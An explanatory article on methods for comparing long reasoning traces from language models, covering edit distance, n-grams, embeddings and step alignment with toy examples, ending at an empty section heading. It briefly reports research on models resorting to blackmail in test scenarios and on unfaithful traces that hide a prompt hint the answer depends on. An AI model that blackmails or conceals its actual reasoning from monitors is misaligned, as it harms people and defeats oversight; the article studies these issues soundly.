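# How to tell whether two long reasoning traces actually reason differently

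## What it means for two reasoning traces to differ

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) uses the broader term "externalized reasoning" for explicit intermediate steps that an observer can inspect, check or reuse, unlike steps that stay inside the model. Reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, write long traces.

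Two traces from the same reasoning model on the same question rarely match word for word, even when their answers agree. The second trace may restate the first in different words, solve the problem a different way, or contain a mistake that the first avoids. We have to tell these cases apart to explain why two answers disagree, or to judge whether five agreeing answers are stronger evidence than one.

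### How a model produces a trace

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each position it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case with four candidate tokens that score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The top token's probability rises to 0.869 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at a temperature of 2. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, often after discarding the least likely tokens. It appends the token to the text and repeats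 the process with the longer text as input, so each draw changes the input to every later one.

One trace is one sample from a very large set of possible traces. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a single sample is a poor basis for claims about which steps cause an outcome. They instead keep the beginning of a trace and have the model write the rest many times. Each complete continuation is a rollout. When they studied scenarios where models resort to blackmail, they drew 100 rollouts per sentence.

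Variation often remains even at temperature zero, when the software always takes the top-scoring token. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines asked a Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

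The cause is rounding. A server processes several users' requests in batches, and the batch size changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. With limited precision, $(a+b)+c$ and $a+(b+c)$ can come out slightly different, which is enough to change which token is chosen when two have nearly equal scores. Once He and colleagues fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 texts were identical. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the same effect as a continuing problem for evaluations that assume temperature zero is reproducible.

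The Feynman case also shows that the first differing word may mean little. Queens is part of New York City, so both texts correctly described the same place at the point where they first differed.

Long reasoning traces are impractical to compare by eye. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) collected 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter model on ten hard mathematics problems. They averaged 144.2 sentences and 4,208 tokens. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) counted 177,687 paragraph-sized steps, about 191 per trace, in 931 traces on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

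Many of those steps do not advance the solution. Models announce plans, recheck results, write "Wait" and go back. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) separates text that makes progress from text that reviews earlier material, and also marks the branches that a model tries and abandons. In a logic puzzle from *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model splits the puzzle into two cases at step 66. At step 86 it drops the second case, which could still have worked, and at steps 87 and 88 it rederives, in new words, what it had derived at step 68. It does not rule out the first case and turn back until step 112. Chen and colleagues found that checks made after the answer also rarely lead to a substantive revision. Two traces can therefore differ by dozens of rechecking steps and still agree on everything that affects the answer.

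### One problem, four traces

The distinctions are easier to see in a small problem, such as adding the whole numbers from 1 to 20 that are not divisible by 3. Here are four possible traces for it, far shorter than real ones.

- Trace A: "The numbers from 1 to 20 add up to 210. The multiples of 3 among them are 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18, which add up to 63. Subtracting, 210 − 63 = 147."
- Trace B: "Start with what has to go: 3 + 6 + 9 + 12 + 15 + 18 makes 63. Everything from 1 through 20 comes to 210. Take away the unwanted part and 147 is left."
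- Trace C: "The wanted numbers fall into neighbouring pairs: 1 and 2, 4 and 5, and so on up to 19 and 20. The pairs come to 3, 9, 15, 21, 27, 33 and 39. So the answer is 3 + 9 + 15 + 21 + 27 + 33 + 39 = 147."
- Trace D: "The numbers from 1 to 20 add up to 210. The multiples of 3 among them are 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, 18 and 21, which add up to 84. Subtracting, 210 − 84 = 126."

Trace D contains one mistake, since 21 lies outside the range. The subtraction that follows is correct arithmetic on a wrong number.

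### Cutting a trace into steps

Comparing traces in more detail than as whole texts starts with splitting each one into steps, and researchers have no agreed definition of a step. *TRACES* (2026) lists four ways they split traces: into tokens or sentences, into paragraphs, at points that depend on the model's behaviour (such as its uncertainty about the next token), and by asking a language model to do it.

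How the traces are divided into steps can decide the result. If traces A and D each count as one paragraph-long step, they have no step in common (0% agreement). If each sentence is a step, they share one step of three (33%). If each multiple of 3 in the list is also its own step, trace A has nine steps (the total, six multiples, their sum and the subtraction), and seven of them appear in trace D (78%). Treating each paragraph as one step also hides the difference in order between A and B, because a single step has no order.

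Most published work splits traces at blank lines, according to *Reasoning Jury* (2026). The paper notes that some models use single line breaks instead, and that a blank line inside code or algebra can split one step in two. Its own rule counts a blank line as a boundary only after the end of a sentence. Bogdan and colleagues prefer to split by sentence because, they argue, a paragraph is more likely to combine separate steps. Figures from Chen and colleagues suggest that this is a real but limited problem. They labelled paragraphs with seventeen categories of reasoning, and 82.2% received exactly one label. Splitting 100 of the traces into sentences instead gave about 1.63 times as many units and left the main patterns broadly intact.

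Computing budgets can also determine where a trace is divided into steps, regardless of the reasoning in it. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) merges neighbouring steps until no more than 100 remain, so a trace of 140 paragraphs becomes 60 steps of one paragraph and 40 steps of two.

Splitting traces into steps with a rule-based parser takes little compute, but the parser can miss boundaries between steps. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares a parser that looks for a model's habitual transition words with GPT-5 Mini's segmentation of 545 traces about graduate-level science questions. Of the parser's steps, 91.5% matched GPT-5 Mini's, 8.4% combined material that GPT-5 Mini had separated, and fewer than 0.1% split material it had kept together. The combined steps are a problem for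 comparing traces because they can hide real differences. The reference segmentation is also a model's judgment, and *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) acknowledges that explicit validation of segmentation methods remains limited.

A method can reduce the problem by letting several steps in one trace match a single step in the other. Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) do this in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, which compares a model's traces for the same question in different languages. When they repeated the analysis using only pairs with equal numbers of steps, their main statistic fell by just 1.0 to 2.9 percentage points on the three evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6. A finding that holds up under such a check deserves more trust than a raw count of shared steps.

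### Six ways to differ

The most visible way two traces can differ is in wording, which includes their words, symbols and layout. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, call this surface-level diversity and include notation, formatting and style of exposition in it. Traces A and B differ in wording throughout. Traces A and D differ only in an extra "21" and a few changed figures, but they reach different answers.

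Step content is what a step states, apart from how it is phrased. A and B have the same step content: the total is 210, the multiples make 63, the difference is 147. To establish this automatically, a program needs some way to recognise that two sentences mean the same thing. The usual tool is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, built so that texts with similar meaning get similar lists. Cosine similarity then compares two lists $u$ and $v$ by the angle between them:

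$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Bogdan and colleagues count two sentences as different in meaning when the value falls below 0.8, the median in their data. Li and colleagues use a stricter method for puzzles, in which a language model translates each step into a fixed vocabulary of facts, so that "Bob lives in the fifth house" and "house 5's name is Bob" become the same entry. Such a method would record a sum of 63 and a sum of 84 as different facts, whereas the embeddings of the two sentences might be close together.

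Two traces can contain the same steps in a different order, as A and B do. Sun and colleagues score content and order separately. On SciBench, a set of university science problems, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Haiku 4.5 had nearly the same agreement in step content across languages (0.59 and 0.57, on a scale from 0 to 1), but their agreement in step order differed clearly (0.32 and 0.47, on a scale from −1 to 1). In every pair the researchers scored, both traces had reached the correct answer.

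Whether a change of order matters depends on which steps use the results of others. A dependency graph shows each step as a point, with an arrow to every step that uses its result. In trace A, the steps that compute 210 and 63 each have an arrow to the subtraction. Neither uses the other's result, so trace B can swap them and keep the same graph. Trace C has a different graph, a chain from the pairs to their sums to the answer.

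Two traces can also state the same results in the same order but depend on them differently. Suppose both state that the total is 210, that the multiples make 63 and that the rest make 147. One gets the 147 by subtracting. The other adds the fourteen remaining numbers directly and uses the first two results only as a check. An error in the 63 would therefore carry into the first trace's answer but not the second's. Similarly, in Li and colleagues' puzzle, the model uses the same kind of phrase to announce a switch at steps 86 and 113, but at step 86 it abandons a case that could still succeed, while at step 113 it leaves one already ruled out.

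An approach is the strategy used to solve the problem, regardless of wording, notation or order of presentation. Lee and colleagues say that two correct solutions follow different approaches if they differ meaningfully in their mathematical tools, in how they set up the problem, or in the viewpoint from which they represent it (for example, coordinates instead of pure geometry). Traces A, B and D all compute a total and remove what does not belong. Trace C never computes the total, so it differs in set-up.

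Readers can disagree about what "meaningfully" covers. If one trace found the 210 by the formula $20 \times 21 / 2$ and another by adding twenty numbers in a row, a strict reader could call that a difference in tools and a lenient one could call it a detail. Comparing the traces' wording will not settle such cases. Lee and colleagues show three real solutions to one problem. The first two share a method but differ in their algebra, while the second and third use different methods in similar notation.

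| Pair | Wording | Step content | Step order | Dependencies | Approach | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | different | same | first two steps swapped | same | same | same |
| A and C | different | different | only the answer to match | different | different | same |
| A and D | nearly the same | sum of multiples and subtraction differ | same | same | same | different |
| B and C | different | different | only the answer to match | different | different | same |
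| B and D | different | sum of multiples and subtraction differ | first two steps swapped | same | same | different |
| C and D | different | different | nothing to match | different | different | different |

The table has no column for internal computation, the remaining way to differ, because the four texts do not determine it.

### The text and the computation behind it

While a model processes text, it represents each token position by lists of numbers called activations. Hydari and Iqbal explain how the model computes the scores for the next token from the list at the last position. They also stress that the same model, given the same preceding text under the same numerical conditions, always produces the same activations. Randomness enters only when the software draws a token.

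Two word-for-word identical traces from the same model and prompt therefore cannot differ in internal computation, apart from rounding. They can differ if the prompt changes. With the line "a teacher thinks the answer is 147" added, the model might write trace A exactly as before even though the hint, and not the arithmetic, determines the answer. Traces A and B have different words, so their activations differ too, even if the model found the 63 by the same internal procedure both times. Checking whether the activations are equal cannot show whether it did.

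Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) defines a faithful trace as one that consistently reflects how the model computes the information that matters to its decision. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes a faithful route, in which the prompt influences the trace and the trace influences the answer, from one in which the prompt influences the answer directly and the trace has no effect on it.

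That picture yields three conditions. The trace must be enough to determine the answer, it must contain everything in the prompt that bears on the answer, and the model must need it. In the example with the teacher's hint, trace A meets the first condition, since anyone who reads it arrives at 147. It fails the second because it omits the hint, and it fails the third if the model would have answered 147 without the trace. Studies reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) have found real models following hints that their traces never mention.

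Nwadike and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate target from validity, which is whether the steps are sound. Trace D is invalid but could be perfectly faithful, if the model really included 21 in its sum. Macar and colleagues also distinguish faithfulness from causal influence. The text of a trace can be a cause of the answer without being a good explanation of it. Once the trace contains the words "add up to 84", they can push the model towards 126, whatever internal process produced them.

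Comparisons of text alone have to stay within these limits. Sun and colleagues state that they study the visible trace and make no claim about hidden computation. This scope is defensible because the visible trace is what users and automated monitors read.

### Which difference matters for which use

Explaining why trace A ends in 147 and trace D in 126 means finding the earliest difference in step content that changes the answer. Differences in wording and harmless reordering are distractions. In a long trace, comparing content is not quite enough, because a model may make a mistake and correct it forty steps later. Rollouts help test whether a particular sentence matters. If continuations from just before the suspect sentence mostly end in 147, and continuations from just after it mostly end in 126, then that sentence changed the answer.

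Checking consistency requires comparing the traces' approaches and what each trace depends on. Suppose a model produces traces A, B and C, all with the answer 147. A and B rely on the same list of multiples, so a mistake in that list would undermine both, and their agreement is only weak support for the answer. C does not use the list, so its agreement counts for more. Comparing only the wording would miss this, because all three texts differ. We also have to compare how different the traces look with the ordinary variation between runs.

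Hidden reasoning is computation that affects the answer but does not appear in the trace, so detecting it requires evidence about the model's internal computation. The two copies of trace A, one written with the teacher's hint in the prompt and one without, match perfectly in wording, content, order, dependencies and approach. An investigator can find the difference only by examining the activations, or by changing the prompt and seeing whether the answer changes.

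## Comparing the wording and the overall meaning

The quickest way to compare two whole traces is to compute a single similarity score for the pair. Some scores measure shared wording, and others measure how close the traces are in overall meaning. Researchers use both kinds to describe how varied a model's solutions are, and sometimes to reward the model for variety during training.

### Counting edits and shared phrases

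Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. The units can be characters or words. If $D(i,j)$ is the distance between the first $i$ units of one text and the first $j$ units of the other, then

$$D(i,j)=\min\big(D(i-1,j)+1,\; D(i,j-1)+1,\; D(i-1,j-1)+c\big)$$

where $c$ is 0 if the two latest units match and 1 if they do not. A program starts from $D(i,0)=i$ and $D(0,j)=j$ and works up to the full texts. Dividing the result by the length of the longer text puts it on a scale from 0 to 1.

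If we ignore capitals and punctuation, and count each number and mathematical sign as a word, turning trace A into trace D takes 5 edits, and the longer text has 36 words (a ratio of 0.14). Turning A into B takes 35 edits for 36 words (0.97), and turning A into C takes 43 edits for 52 words (0.83). By this ratio, C is closer to A than B is, although B uses A's method and C doesn't. B moves the list of multiples to the front, which greatly increases the edit distance, while C happens to share scattered words with A in the same order.

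N-gram distance ignores where a phrase stands. An n-gram is a run of $n$ neighbouring words. If the n-gram $g$ occurs $k_A(g)$ times in one text and $k_B(g)$ times in the other, the distance is

$$d_n=1-\frac{\sum_g \min\big(k_A(g),\,k_B(g)\big)}{\sum_g \max\big(k_A(g),\,k_B(g)\big)}$$

Lee and colleagues use pairs of words (bigrams), which matched differences in approach better than runs of three or four words. Traces A and B share two bigrams, "from 1" and "to 210", for a distance of 0.97. A and C also share two, "up to" and "= 147", for a distance of 0.98. B and C share five because both write out sums with plus signs, so they look more alike than A and B, with a distance of 0.94. If the program first deletes mathematical signs, a step most users would never notice, A and B become the more similar pair, with a distance of 0.89 compared with 1.00 for B and C.

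Self-BLEU applies the same idea to a set of solutions. BLEU, a score from machine translation, combines the shares of a text's one-, two-, three- and four-word runs that also occur in reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each of $N$ solutions against all the others and averages the results:

$$\text{Self-BLEU}(S)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{BLEU}\big(s_i,\,S\setminus\{s_i\}\big)$$

Researchers usually report 1 minus this value, so that higher means more varied. For two texts, that value is the average of BLEU in both directions, and *IDEAlign* (Nam, Langlois and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for pairs. A shares no four-word run with B or C, so both pairs get a BLEU of zero and count as completely different. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adds smoothing, a small correction that prevents such zeros. It also reports a score based on the longest sequence of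 words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. On that score, A is as similar to B as it is to C (0.28 each).

The share of unique equations is a measure for mathematics. A program extracts every equation from a set of solutions and divides the number of distinct equations by the total. Trace A contains one equation, 210 − 63 = 147. B contains none, because it writes "makes 63", and C contains one that differs from A's. The share is therefore 1 for both A with B and A with C. The measure would be more informative on longer solutions, but it would count $y = mx + b$ and $mx - y + b = 0$ as two equations unless the program also simplified what it extracted.

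| Measure (higher = more different) | A and B | A and C | A and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance in words, divided by the longer length | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| Bigram distance | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| 1 − Self-BLEU, without smoothing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Share of unique equations | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Three of the four measures identify A and D as near-copies, but none of them shows that A uses the same method as B and a different one from C.

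### One embedding for a whole trace

Embeddings should do better with trace B, since they are meant to capture meaning. An embedding model first computes a list of numbers $h_t$ for each of the $m$ tokens. Many models then average these into one list for the whole text, a step called mean pooling:

$$e=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}h_t$$

Others use the list at one special token instead. The score for a pair is the cosine similarity of its two lists, and the cosine distance is 1 minus that score.

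A whole-trace embedding changes little when the trace is reworded. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) describes a way to rewrite traces to make it harder for competitors to train models on them. Original traces had an average cosine similarity of 0.950 with their rewritten versions and 0.889 with their summaries.

We should therefore expect a high similarity between traces A and B. But A and C should also score high, because they discuss the same problem with many of the same numbers and the same answer. A and D would probably score highest, since they differ by a few figures. The exact values depend on the embedding model, and a raw cosine means little without knowing what that model gives for unrelated texts. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) measured this on Reddit comments.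 Random pairs averaged 0.111 with all-mpnet-base-v2, 0.520 with BGE and 0.924 with DeBERTa, which was never trained to compare sentences. So a similarity of 0.9 is strong evidence of related content with all-mpnet-base-v2 but no evidence with DeBERTa.

Length also affects the score. Liu and Shu cut each of 20,000 comments to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. From 10 to 150 words, the average similarity rose from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE and from 0.904 to 0.968 with DeBERTa, but stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with all-mpnet-base-v2. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) attributes this effect mostly to changes of subject within a text, which averaging blends together, and less to length itself. Long reasoning traces change subject often as they move between set-up, attempts and checks.

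Liu and Shu used an easy test that would also work on traces. They had found an apparent rise in similarity among conservative users compared with liberal ones. To check it, they replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length and recomputed the rise. The random comments reproduced 81% of it. If a model's traces seem to become more alike over training while also becoming longer, the same test would show how much of the change comes from length.

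### When a trace exceeds the input limit

Embedding models accept a limited amount of text, and many traces are longer. Sentence Transformers, a widely used software library, cuts longer texts down to the first tokens that fit, according to its documentation page *Computing Embeddings*. The limit is 256 tokens for the popular model all-MiniLM-L6-v2. A maintainer confirms in the forum thread *max model size / max seq length* that it is 384 for all-mpnet-base-v2. With the 256-token limit, a model would process only about the first 6% of an average trace in Bogdan and colleagues' mathematics collection. Two traces with the same first 256 tokens would get a cosine similarity of exactly 1, even if they differed from then on.

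The library does this without warning. Chen, Liang and colleagues use all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to embed answers of up to 8,192 tokens. At the default setting, most of a long answer would have no effect on its embedding. They acknowledge that embedding similarity is an "imperfect proxy" for differences in reasoning.

Raising the limit does not help much, because the model learned from short texts. Aarsen, in *"max_seq_length": 512 in sentence_bert_config.json*, doubled it to 512 tokens on a document search benchmark, and the score fell slightly, from 0.472 to 0.461. The best result, 0.597, came from cutting every text to 32 tokens. A text's opening often reveals its topic, which is enough for search, but two traces on the same problem already share a topic, so identifying it does not help tell them apart.

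Commercial services can behave differently. OpenAI's embedding service, for example, returns an error for a text of 10,001 tokens because its limit is 8,192 (OpenAI, 2023). OpenAI's *embedding long inputs* gives code for one remedy, which is to split the text into chunks, embed each chunk and take a weighted average. This uses the whole trace, but the order of the chunks doesn't affect the average. A trace in which the model tries a method and then abandons it could get the same embedding as one in which it starts differently and ends with that method.

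Embeddings do not represent all parts of a text equally well, even when the text fits within the limit. Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, joined three to six Wikipedia articles into one document and tried them in different orders. The document's embedding best represented whichever article came first, though the effect was smaller in English and Chinese than in the other four languages. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) found the same tendency in much shorter English passages. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, one set of full passages had an average similarity of 0.87 to their own beginnings, 0.75 to their middles and 0.73 to their ends. Reasoning traces often begin by restating the problem, so this bias could make two traces for the same problem look similar even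 if their reasoning differs.

Similar openings are also weak evidence that two traces will reach the same answer. In *DeepPrune*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 traces per problem from four reasoning models and tried to predict from the openings whether a pair's answers would match. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a random same-answer pair scores higher than a random different-answer pair, so 0.5 is guessing. Cosine similarity between embeddings of the openings reached 0.58, and a small language model that compared the two openings reached 0.66 to 0.68. This doesn't directly test whether embeddings capture reasoning, because traces can reach the same answer by different methods, but it does show that similar openings are a poor reason to stop one of two traces early.

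### Testing the scores against people's judgments

Lee and colleagues tested most directly whether these scores reflect the approach. They took 20 competition math problems from the MATH dataset and chose four pairs of correct solutions for each, two pairs that shared an approach and two that did not. For each of the 80 pairs, two people from a pool of 17 independently judged whether the approach was the same. All 17 had at least a bachelor's degree in an engineering-related field.

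The two judges agreed on 80% of the pairs, and the researchers settled the rest. Agreement was 91% in algebra but 67% in geometry and in counting and probability. That is not high, since two people would agree by chance about half the time. Some of a measure's apparent errors on those subjects may therefore come from an unclear boundary between approaches.

Bigram distance and cosine distance both disagreed with the human labels in both directions. Lee and colleagues trace this to two features of mathematical writing. One is shared scaffolding, the text that almost any correct solution contains, such as restated conditions, common set-up steps and the formatting of the answer. They measure it by giving each word $w$ a prevalence $p(w)$, the share of correct solutions to the problem that contain it. A word found in 24 of 32 solutions gets 0.75. A solution's scaffolding score is the average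 over its $|T_i|$ words, and a problem's score is the average over its solutions:

$$r(s_i)=\frac{1}{|T_i|}\sum_{w\in T_i}p(w)$$

The median problem scored 61.2%. Both measures were much worse at separating same-approach from different-approach pairs on problems above the median than on those below it. The explanation is plausible, because the part of the text that reflects the approach has less weight when the shared part is larger. But the score also counts ordinary words such as "the", so 61.2% overstates how much of a solution is mathematical set-up.

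The other feature is paraphrase. The researchers rewrote each solution in two ways that kept its approach. The lighter rewrite changed only local wording or notation, such as turning $y = mx + b$ into $mx - y + b = 0$. The heavier one also changed the presentation, such as from wordy to compact. The lighter rewrite alone pushed same-approach pairs further apart than original pairs with different approaches, and the heavier one added little. Traces A and B show the same problem on a small scale.

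Lee and colleagues then ran a larger test with five measures, on problems that have at least three workable approaches. They used a language model to group the solutions by approach, after checking it against the human labels. For each comparison they drew two sets of four solutions, one of which covered exactly one more approach than the other. A measure $D$ succeeded if it gave that set the higher diversity score, and its result was the success rate over $B = 500$ comparisons per problem:

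$$C(D)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbb{1}\big[D(S_{\text{high}}^{(b)})>D(S_{\text{low}}^{(b)})\big]$$

Tier 1 compares one approach with two, tier 2 two with three, and tier 3 three with four. The measures did well in tier 1 but much worse in tiers 2 and 3. The pattern held for three models that wrote the solutions, several other embedding models and a harder set of problems.

Part of that drop comes from the design of the test. Four solutions form six pairs, and the number of pairs with different approaches rises from none to four in tier 1, but only from four to five in tier 2 and from five to six in tier 3. Any measure that averages noisy distances between pairs would therefore do worse on the later tiers. The drop shows that the measures are too noisy to count approaches, but it does not prove that they respond to a different property once several approaches are present.

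Lee and colleagues also compared single pairs, which avoids the averaging, and the measures performed at about their tier 1 level. Cosine distance was the weakest for all three models, and bigram distance was the strongest for two of them. A measure based on separate steps did no better than bigrams. The embeddings, which are meant to capture meaning rather than wording, reflected differences in approach less accurately than a simple count of shared word pairs.

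Results on other kinds of text are similar. Nam and colleagues asked experts which of three teaching comments differed most in its ideas, and found that BLEU and 16 embedding models matched the experts poorly and were sensitive to style and length. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) tested whether embeddings could find similar traces among 45 from a multi-agent system, five for each of nine questions. The ten closest matches contained 13.3% of the similar traces with one embedding model and 22.2% with another, while ten random picks would find about 23%. This test should carry little weight, because the sample is small and results at or below chance are surprising.

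### Near-duplicates and cheap screening

These scores are still useful for checking whether two texts are nearly the same. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) uses embeddings to find repetition within a trace, counting a sentence as redundant if its cosine similarity to an earlier one exceeds 0.85. The researchers checked this threshold by reading 100 traces per dataset and found that pairs above it had almost identical meanings. Single sentences also fit easily within the input limit.

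Traces A and D are near-copies by most of the measures above, but one is right and the other is wrong. Removing near-copies from a collection of whole traces could therefore lose the most informative pair. Grouping the traces by final answer first, and removing duplicates only within each group, avoids this.

The scores can also help identify cases that deserve a closer look. In *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026), several AI agents judge whether a piece of online content breaks the rules, and the system averages the cosine similarity over all pairs of their traces. A low average means that the agents gave different justifications. A high average with different verdicts means that they mentioned similar considerations but applied them differently. The paper presents these as interpretations of textual similarity, not of the underlying reasoning.

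Lee and colleagues' tier 1 result supports a similar use for mathematics. If the average distance within a set of solutions is unusually low for that problem, the model may be using a single approach, and someone should read a few of the solutions to check. Easy problems may have no other approach. Of the 1,319 school-level word problems they checked in GSM8K, only 9 had at least three workable approaches.

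## Aligning the traces step by step

Step alignment matches each step of one trace to its counterpart in the other, if it has one. Unlike a score for a whole trace, it shows which parts of the two traces correspond, which steps appear in only one trace, and whether the shared steps come in the same order.

### Edit distance over steps

Edit distance works on steps as well as on words. Let T be the step that finds the total of 210, M the step that adds up the multiples of 3 to get 63, and R the subtraction that leaves 147. Trace A is T, M, R, and trace B is M, T, R. Turning A into B takes 2 edits, deleting T from the front and inserting it after M.

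The longest common subsequence is the longest series of steps that two traces share in the same order, with gaps allowed. For A and B its length is 2 (either T, R or M, R). Kendall's tau measures order alone. Among the $n$ steps that both traces contain, a program counts the pairs that come in the same order in both traces and the pairs that come in opposite orders:

$$\tau=\frac{n_{\text{same}}-n_{\text{opposite}}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

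Tau is 1 if the order is identical and −1 if it is reversed. A and B order two pairs the same way and one pair (T and M) differently, so tau is 1/3. The two traces use the same approach, but this value makes them look substantially different.

| Pair | Edit distance | Longest common subsequence | Kendall's tau | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 2 | 1/3 | order only |
| A and C | 2 | 1 | undefined | approach |
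| A and D | 2 | 1 | undefined | one mistake and its consequence |

The table counts C's last step as a match for R because both arrive at 147. Tau is undefined for two of the pairs because it needs at least two shared steps. Edit distance is the same for a harmless swap, a different method and a wrong answer. Some versions count a swap of two neighbours as a single edit, which would reduce the distance between A and B to 1, but a step that moves further would still count as two edits.

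Real steps rarely match exactly, so a program has to score how similar two steps are. *The Shape of Reasoning* (2025) uses embeddings for this, to compare models' traces on AIME problems with reference solutions. It then applies Smith–Waterman alignment, a method from biology for finding similar stretches in two genetic sequences. In its standard form, the program fills in a table of scores:

$$F(u,v)=\max\big(0,\; F(u-1,v-1)+s(u,v),\; F(u-1,v)-g,\; F(u,v-1)-g\big)$$

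Here $s(u,v)$ is positive if step $u$ of one trace resembles step $v$ of the other and negative if it does not, and $g$ is the penalty for skipping a step. The 0 lets the alignment begin anywhere, so a false start at the beginning of a trace does not lower the score. The program finds the best-scoring stretch and reports its average score and the share of the reference steps it covers.

Matches in such an alignment cannot cross, so aligning A with B can match only two of the three steps, even if all three have perfect counterparts.

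### Reasoning Path Divergence

Matching steps regardless of their order avoids this problem. *Reasoning Path Divergence* (Ju, Qin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model, Qwen3-14B, to summarise each trace in three to five steps, then matches each step to the most similar step anywhere in the other trace. The summaries are meant to describe the method, not the figures. For a problem about two pipes filling a tank, the prompt lists "Calculate 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2" as too concrete and gives "Combine the individual rates to find the total work rate" as the better version.

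The researchers then compute an embedding $e$ for each summary step. If the shorter summary has steps $a_1,\dots,a_m$ and the longer one has steps $b_1,\dots,b_n$, the divergence is

$$D=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\min_{j}\Big(1-\cos\big(e(a_i),e(b_j)\big)\Big)$$

$D$ is the average cosine distance from each step of the shorter summary to the nearest step of the longer one. A and B should score close to 0, since every step of one has a counterpart in the other and the order of the steps doesn't affect $D$.

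The formula is asymmetric because it only matches steps from the shorter summary to the longer one. Ju and colleagues chose this so that a solution that spells out another in more detail does not count as different. *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (2026), which adopts the measure, gives a second reason: a new step in the shorter solution still raises the score, even if the longer one covers every other step.

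The drawback is that a new step in the longer solution does not affect the divergence. Suppose a trace solves our problem by subtraction, as A does, and then confirms the result by pairing, as C does. Its divergence from both A and C would be near 0, although A and C are far apart. The score can also change when the two summaries are swapped, because the published algorithm treats the first one as the shorter if they have the same number of steps. Such ties must be common when every summary has three, four or five steps.

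Reasoning Path Divergence spreads solutions out more than embeddings of the full text do. Across 8,986 pairs of solutions, most full-text distances fell between 0 and 0.04. In one pair, both solutions find the constant term of a sum of polynomial products, but one expands everything and the other multiplies only the constant terms. Their full-text distance was 0.015, at the 44th percentile of all pairs, while their Reasoning Path Divergence was 0.259, at the 87th percentile.

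For a broader test, Ju and colleagues took 100 mathematics problems with at least ten long solutions each. They used each method to pick the two most different solutions to every problem, then used Qwen3-14B to judge whether their strategies differed.

| Method of picking the pair | Pairs judged to use different strategies |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 27% |
| Embedding of the full text | 40% |
| Choice by a language model | 44% |
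| Embedding of the whole summary | 48% |
| Reasoning Path Divergence | 53% |

The best result is low, since the judge found that nearly half of the pairs the measure ranked as most different used the same strategy. This is partly because many problems had no pair with different strategies. Qwen3-14B found that all solutions followed a single strategy for 58% of problems in a separate check of the 1,600 from which the 100 came.

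The judge also called pairs different too often. On 100 pairs that people had labelled, it was right about 78, but it called 13 of the 50 same-strategy pairs different (26%). The 27% for random choice is therefore about what we would expect if none of the random pairs differed. If the judge's error rates were the same in the main test, the true figures would be about 48% for Reasoning Path Divergence and 25% for full-text embeddings.

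The measure's lead over an embedding of the whole summary is only 5 points, which could easily be chance with 100 problems. Of its 13-point gain over full-text embeddings, 8 points came from summarising the solutions rather than from matching steps. The judge also saw the summaries alongside the full solutions, which may have favoured the methods that use summaries.

Reasoning Path Divergence was also the step-based measure that did no better than shared word pairs when Lee and colleagues compared single pairs of solutions. Their task, deciding whether a given pair differs, is harder than finding the most different pair among ten or more solutions, which requires only that the extreme scores be informative. The measure is therefore better suited to choosing which solutions to read first than to deciding whether two given traces differ in approach.

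### Separate scores for content and order

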